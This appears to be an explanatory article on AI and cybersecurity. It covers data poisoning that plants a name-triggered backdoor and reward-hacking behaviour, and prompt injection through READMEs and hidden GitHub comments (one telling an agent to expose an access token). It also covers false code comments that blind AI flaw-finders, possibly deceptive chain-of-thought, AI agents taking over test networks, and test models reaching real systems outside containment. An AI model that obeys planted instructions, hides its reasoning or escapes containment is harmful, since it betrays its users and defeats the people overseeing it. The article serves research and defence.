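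Their explanation is that the poisoned examples alone are ambiguous. The number task and the name Michael always occur together, so training can link German to either. It favors the task, which is a much larger part of each example, and the link then does nothing in an ordinary conversation. Clean examples show the task without the German influence, which leaves the name as the better explanation. The team expressed this as a formula for *L*, the fraction of the trait that appears when the trigger does:

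*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*p* + *c*/(*a* + *qn*))

Here *p* is the number of poisoned examples, *n* is the number of clean ones, and *q* measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the team's illustrative values, *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give *L* = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3 percent. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples shrinks the last term from 30 to 0.015 and raises *L* to about 76 percent. Adding unrelated clean data (*q* = 0) leaves *L* at about 3 percent. The formula reproduces the general pattern, but its near match with the observed 72 percent is not evidence for it, because the team chose the constants by hand.

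The effect also appeared when the poison was a set of examples of cheating on tasks, under an instruction to care only about passing the grading script. When the model was trained on these examples alone, 6.7 percent of its answers under that instruction were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to people's interests. The figure was 15.7 percent when clean examples made up four-fifths of the data. The language models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the team has not tried the method on larger ones or in training from scratch. Still, a company that trains a test model on a suspicious batch of data and sees nothing wrong can't conclude that the batch will be harmless in the full mixture.

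### English as source code

Writing text that an agent will read is a quicker attack than poisoning, which requires an attacker to reach the training data and wait for a new model. On the Silver Bullet Security Podcast, Vigna said that "the new source code is English" and that people have not fully realized it. A programmer may think of a README, the file that introduces a software package, as a description, but an agent that reads it may treat it as instructions. McGraw had asked about attacks carried out by agents with legitimate access, and Vigna described a group of such agents as a swarm of confused deputies, meaning programs that use their real authority on behalf of the wrong person.

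Researchers call this kind of attack indirect prompt injection. It works because an LLM receives its user's instructions and other people's text in a single stream and has no reliable way to tell them apart.

In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) planted README instructions to send away private files, wording them to resemble ordinary setup steps. A commercial agent followed the instructions in up to 85 percent of tests, and none of the 15 people in a related study noticed them.

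Real attacks of this kind are rare so far. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched 142.7 million bug reports, proposed changes and comments on the code-sharing site GitHub for instructions to AI in text that the site hides from human readers. They found 43 attacks. In one, hidden text in an ordinary-looking bug report for Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, told the agent that sorts such reports to expose an access token. They found only four attacks in the READMEs of two million popular projects, and these were two texts and their copies. One text told any LLM to buy "BETA tokens", and the other told coding agents to run a long installation and training procedure without asking the user to confirm. The search did not cover visible instructions, so the true number is higher.

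Two-thirds of the hidden AI instructions outside READMEs came from projects coordinating their own agents, for instance to stop two agents from taking the same task. The rate of such messages grew fivefold between June and September 2026. These developers are programming with comments, which is good evidence for Vigna's comparison. The practice also creates a new risk, because anyone who can post a comment can imitate the format.

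Nakibly and Babo then gave the 43 attacks to five current models, with simulated tools that recorded commands without running them. Four models never carried out a planted instruction. The fifth, a small, fast OpenAI model suited to routine sorting, did so in eight cases. One of the four, Claude Opus 5.5, returned no answer in 22 cases, so it didn't do the legitimate task either. Removing hidden comments stopped every attack, but it would also delete the messages that projects leave for their own agents. Nakibly and Babo therefore recommend removing only the hidden comments that outsiders write.

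These results probably differ from the 85 percent figure because the models in the GitHub test were newer and many of the real attacks were crude. The crude attacks were openly presented as system overrides, whereas Kao's team had imitated normal documentation. Better-written attacks might succeed more often against the same models.

An agent's task also affects how often attacks succeed. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, planted malicious scripts, rather than English instructions, in 20 real projects and ran OpenAI's Codex agent on them 1,920 times. The scripts stole a secret in 45.5 percent of runs when the user had asked the agent to run the project's tests, but in only 8.6 percent when the task was to fix a bug. Running tests means executing files that someone else wrote, and fixing a bug involves less of that and more reading.

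### False comments and stated reasoning

Text can also stop an AI from finding a flaw. Vigna's students put comments in their iCTF challenges saying that the code had no vulnerability. Other comments said that it belonged to a national security project and that finding a flaw would cause a terrible problem, or that someone's children would be kidnapped. Vigna said that in some cases the AI then failed to find the flaw, though he gave no figures.

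The comments' false statement that the code was safe may have misled the AI, or the AI may have detected the flaw and not reported it because of the threatened harm. *ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) gives some evidence that false statements are enough, since comments vouching for the code made AI detectors miss flaws they had otherwise caught.

To find out which of these happened, Vigna would probably read what the model wrote as it worked. McGraw asked him whether there would one day be a debugger that shows what happens inside neural networks. Vigna called the study of a model's internals very important but said he treats LLMs as black boxes. He expects explanations to come from the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out as it works toward an answer, and from the messages it exchanges with its tools.

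McGraw objected that the model might be lying in its chain of thought to mislead the reader. Vigna agreed and called this a new challenge. He compared it to the film that gave gaslighting its name, in which a husband makes the lights flicker to convince his wife that she is going mad. She learns the truth when a guest sees the flicker too. Vigna asked who could fill the guest's role for someone relying on an LLM, and the two left open whether the answer lies in the model's internals.

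Zhu and colleagues compared what agents wrote with what happened on the machine, though they did not look for false reasoning. A decoy server recorded whether a script had sent out the secret, and an LLM checked the agent's messages for warnings. Agents running tests lost the secret most often, yet they gave fewer warnings than agents setting up a project. Explicit security rules led to more warnings but no significant drop in thefts, often because the warning came after the script had run. The agents were not necessarily lying, since they may not have noticed the script. But someone who read only their messages could have missed the theft, which the server recorded without access to the model's internals. For harm that leaves a trace outside the model, such a record could play the part of Vigna's guest.

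## Whether AI agents favor attackers or defenders

The offense-defense balance describes whether a technology helps attackers or defenders of computer systems more. Vigna thinks the balance could shift toward defenders, but that depends on a kind of automated defense that nobody has fully built. His institute, ACTION, is trying to build it.

### ACTION's plan for automated defense

The National Science Foundation launched ACTION, the Institute for Agent-based Cyber Threat Intelligence and Operation, in 2023 with $20 million over five years. UC Santa Barbara leads it, and a dozen campuses take part. In UC Santa Barbara's *New ACTION Institute Teams Humans and AI to Fight Cyberattacks*, Vigna says that keeping up with attacks requires smart automation, which means AI.

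Sonia Fernandez of UC Santa Barbara describes the kind of attack Vigna has in mind. Criminals plant a vulnerability in software that a city uses to run its water and power. They then take over one part of the system after another, and each step looks like a glitch or a slightly odd connection. The city's detection system has learned from past attacks, but this one doesn't resemble them, so no alarm goes off before the water and power stop.

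ACTION therefore aims to combine learning with reasoning. A learning system recognizes events that resemble its training examples, while a reasoning system can use general knowledge to draw conclusions about events it has never seen. For instance, it could start from the knowledge that a water pump's controller has no reason to contact a server abroad. The institute plans agents for each stage of defense, including some that would assess a system's weak points, others that would detect attacks and identify who was behind them, and others that would contain the damage and restore service. Vigna again compared the defender to a goalkeeper, who can't cover the whole goal but can use hints about the other team's tactics to decide where to concentrate.

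He judges success by whether agents share knowledge and combine tools in new ways, such as linking a forum post to a connection made by malware. Suppose one agent reads criminal forums and notes a server address that a seller mentions. Another agent watches a hospital's network and sees a computer contact that address once, which is too little to raise an alarm. Together, the two facts justify isolating the computer. But an attacker who knew that defensive agents read forums could post the address of a harmless server that the hospital needs and trick the agents into cutting it off.

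That may be one reason to keep people involved. Vigna told the university that he wants a human in the loop in an efficient and targeted way. This approach is more cautious than the rules of the contests Shellphish entered, which banned human help, but it is somewhat slower.

The AI Cyber Challenge tested only a small part of the plan. Shellphish's system had to find and patch flaws, but it didn't have to detect an intruder or restore a service. According to the ACTION Institute, Elisa Bertino leads its research on response and recovery. Vigna's forecast depends on those later stages at least as much as on patching.

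### The National Academies paper

In June 2026, Vigna set out the forecast with Nadya Bliss of Arizona State University and Paul England, a former Microsoft engineer, in the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity*. The National Academies are nonprofit institutions that advise the United States on science and technology. The paper is a "rapid expert consultation" meant to inform decisions, and it makes no formal recommendations.

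Its argument starts from the claim that AI speeds up most of the attacker's work and a smaller part of the defender's. With AI, attackers can find flaws, write exploits and compose deceptive emails in fewer steps and less time, and they need nobody's permission to do so. Defenders have to check whether an alert is real, coordinate across teams and install patches without breaking anything. An agent might write a patch for a hospital's records system in minutes, but someone must still test it with the hospital's other software and choose a time to take the system down.

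Capable AI agents could also ease the shortage of skilled hackers that limits the most ambitious attacks. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, noted that sophisticated operations take months of planning and thousands of hours of labor. Even states with skilled hackers don't have enough of them to attack everything they would like to.

In the longer term, Bliss, England and Vigna expect companies to move from occasional checks to continuous defense. Today a company might test its network once a year and patch on a schedule. In the system they describe, agents would constantly look for flaws, fix them, watch for intruders and respond to incidents, using a shared, up-to-date picture of the network. The defenders' advantage would come from visibility, because a company can give its own agents complete records of its machines, while an attacker has to discover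 the same facts from outside.

The paper compares the present with the late 1990s and early 2000s, when organizations connected to the internet faster than they learned to protect themselves. Better practices, regulation and cyber insurance followed only after major incidents. If the comparison holds, defenders may catch up only after considerable damage. Vigna told Galvin (2026), in *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*, that AI "may shift the advantage to the defenders" if investment and collaboration come with it.

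The forecast has no dates, which makes it hard to refute. When asked in ASU News' *AI is a cybersecurity problem* how long the dangerous period would last, Bliss gave no estimate and said it depended on coordination, incentives and investment. According to the paper, there is also no widely accepted way to measure how well AI systems attack or defend, so people may disagree about whether the balance has changed even after it has.

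### Whether repair can keep pace with discovery

Between January 1 and November 9, 2026, 93,450 CVEs, the entries in the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities, were published, according to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck. Garrity argues that repair has fallen far behind. His main evidence is Project Glasswing, a program that began in April 2026, in which Anthropic gives selected organizations its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software.

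Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws in open-source projects. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives Garrity's breakdown of it as of November 2:

| Status of ledger entry | Number |
|---|---|
| Reported to the project's maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
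| Total | 7,349 |

By this count, maintainers had fixed about 4 percent of the flaws reported to them. Fixes fell further behind between September 8 and November 2, when the program added 11,813 findings and 15 fixes, or about 215 findings a day and one fix every four days.

However, most of those findings are unchecked candidates. Of the 37,966 that Anthropic had counted by November 2, outside reviewers had examined 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). Some coverage divided the number of fixes by all 37,966, a total that combines confirmed flaws with unconfirmed candidates.

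The ledger also misses repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly make to their own products, according to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026). Garrity traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, twice the number of fixes in the ledger, which suggests that the ledger was out of date. Later in November, Anthropic put the number of confirmed patches at 629, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). That is still only about one in eight of the 5,087 flaws it said it had identified in open-source projects.

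Some of the duplicates may be for flaws that have already been fixed. Garrity thinks that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaw first. But if other researchers keep finding the same flaws, attackers with similar tools can find them too, which makes a long queue of unfixed reports more dangerous.

Human review is the bottleneck both for those who report flaws and for the maintainers who receive the reports. Anthropic said in October that it was short of people to validate its findings, and it has sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for everything in bulk. It also launched a scanner that leaves the checking to maintainers. The curl project, whose data-transfer tool also featured in the AI Cyber Challenge, had published 34 of Anthropic's reports by early November. It rejected 19, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and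 had nine still to assess. That confirmation rate is much lower than the 94 percent accuracy on Anthropic's dashboard, although one project is a small sample.

Contest systems took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch, so writing patches is probably no longer the slowest step. Large software makers, which can pay people to handle the other steps, have done far better than the ledger suggests. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says that major companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

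The many newly discovered flaws have also led to fewer attacks than one might expect. VulnCheck found evidence of exploitation for only two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic, or 0.45 percent. This offers some reassurance about flaws that defenders find and disclose, but it reveals little about flaws that attackers find with their own tools and keep secret.

In early November, the NCSC had seen no rise in exploitation to match the rise in discoveries of weaknesses. Three weeks later, it reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency added that none of the weaknesses were new. Attackers were using agents to exploit them faster and more cheaply, mostly against organizations that had neglected basic precautions.

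This fits the National Academies paper's short-term forecast but is less encouraging for the long term. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that the usual debate overlooks "trailing-edge organizations", which depend on old software and have too few security staff. A large technology company may be able to use AI to prove its software correct, but a small manufacturer with a machine that runs on a discontinued operating system may have no patch available, or nobody to install one. Defenders as a group could have better tools than attackers while many organizations become easier to attack.

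### Whether defenders' knowledge is a lasting advantage

The visibility argument is strongest for networks, where the owner can list every machine, account and connection. It is weaker for the software that runs on them, because anyone can read open-source code, and tools such as angr let an attacker analyze commercial programs without the source code. An agent that finds a flaw in a popular program gives a criminal the same knowledge it would give the program's maintainer.

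Attackers also have advantages that better information doesn't remove. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several, including the freedom to choose the target, time and goal. It also notes that defense has to be reliable and involves more bureaucracy. A company might know about a weak server for months and still lack approval to replace it. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, similarly warned that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

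A test in late 2026 showed how quickly an attacking agent can learn a network it has never seen. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network built by the institute, which tests AI for the UK government. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to take over the institute's earlier network, which was small and weakly defended. Zero Energy had stronger controls, and its builders had not planted a way in. OpenAI's two Astra models broke in on every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168.

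The designers of Zero Energy knew the network better than any attacker could, but the models still found routes the designers had not intended. Defenders can therefore know how a network is built without knowing how someone could break into it.

But the test had no active defenders to watch the network, block a suspicious account or disconnect a machine after the first strange command. An intruder has to explore, and each step can leave a trace that continuous defense is meant to catch, so the experiment did not measure the advantage that Bliss, England and Vigna describe. The institute had also turned off the models' safeguards against misuse, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than planned.

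The low cost could even help defenders. A company could run the same kind of model against its own network for a few hundred dollars, give it the full configuration so that it doesn't have to explore, and close the routes it finds before an attacker tries them. The company would have to repeat this whenever the network or the available models changed, and it would need people to make the repairs. A defender's knowledge is therefore a lasting advantage only for organizations that can act on it quickly. A more informative test would put a defending agent, with full records and the power to isolate machines, against an attacking agent that starts from outside.

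### Limiting access and containing models

If attackers benefit first, governments and AI companies could try to delay them by keeping the strongest models from them. The National Academies paper says that controlled access, export restrictions on hardware and limits on distribution may delay attackers, but that none of these measures will last, because capable models spread around the world, including open ones that anyone can download. It therefore emphasizes resilience more, which is the ability of systems to withstand attacks and recover from them.

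The NCSC's November report supports this. Attackers were combining freely available hacking software with AI models. Some used "cheap, capable open models", which restrictions on the best models didn't cover, and others bypassed the restrictions through illegal resellers.

The best argument for restrictions is how much models can improve from one generation to the next. GPT-5.6 Sol never got through Zero Energy, but its successors always did, so keeping the newest model from attackers for even six months could deny them a real capability. Restrictions may also partly explain why the attacks reported in November used only familiar weaknesses. The evidence can't settle this, because familiar weaknesses are often the easiest way in, whatever tools an attacker has.

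Limiting access to AI models can also hurt defenders. In the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* (June 2026), security executives and technical leaders asked the US government to lift export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos. One compromise is to give defenders the best models first. In August, more than 100 companies signed an open letter asking AI labs to provide their best models to hospitals, infrastructure providers and similar organizations, according to The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026). OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* lists Broadcom, where Vigna works, as a signatory.

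Glasswing showed that early access is of limited use without people to act on the results. Anthropic widened its program to three levels of access in October, but experts Todd cited in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* still considered repair the bottleneck. A head start for defenders would help more if it came with money and staff for the hospitals and volunteer projects that have to install the fixes. The August letter asks governments to help fund cyber defense.

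Containment addresses a different danger, that a model may attack a target its operator never intended. During security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. In October, 420 scientists responded with *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). They recommended that organizations keep models with hacking abilities in strongly isolated environments, by default with no internet connection. They also called for an international body to set standards for safer ways of giving models more access, and for mandatory reports of every containment failure, which would eventually be made public.

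Better resilience would limit the damage from an escaped model, but containment deserves priority for preventing such accidents because a lab can isolate its own test systems within weeks, whereas replacing the old software in hospitals and power plants will take years. The National Academies paper's emphasis on resilience is more convincing for criminals who deliberately run open models, since containment offers little protection against them.

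The two approaches conflict over defensive agents. Continuous defense requires agents that can monitor a whole network and act on it quickly, often while connected to the internet. The scientists want to limit the actions of any connected model according to how well people can predict its behavior, and they say people currently can't predict it very well. An agent that can only recommend isolating a machine is safer than one that can do so without approval, but an intruder may have moved on before anyone approves the recommendation. Vigna's approach of keeping a human in the loop would satisfy the scientists more easily than full autonomy would, but it would reduce some of the speed his long-term forecast depends on.
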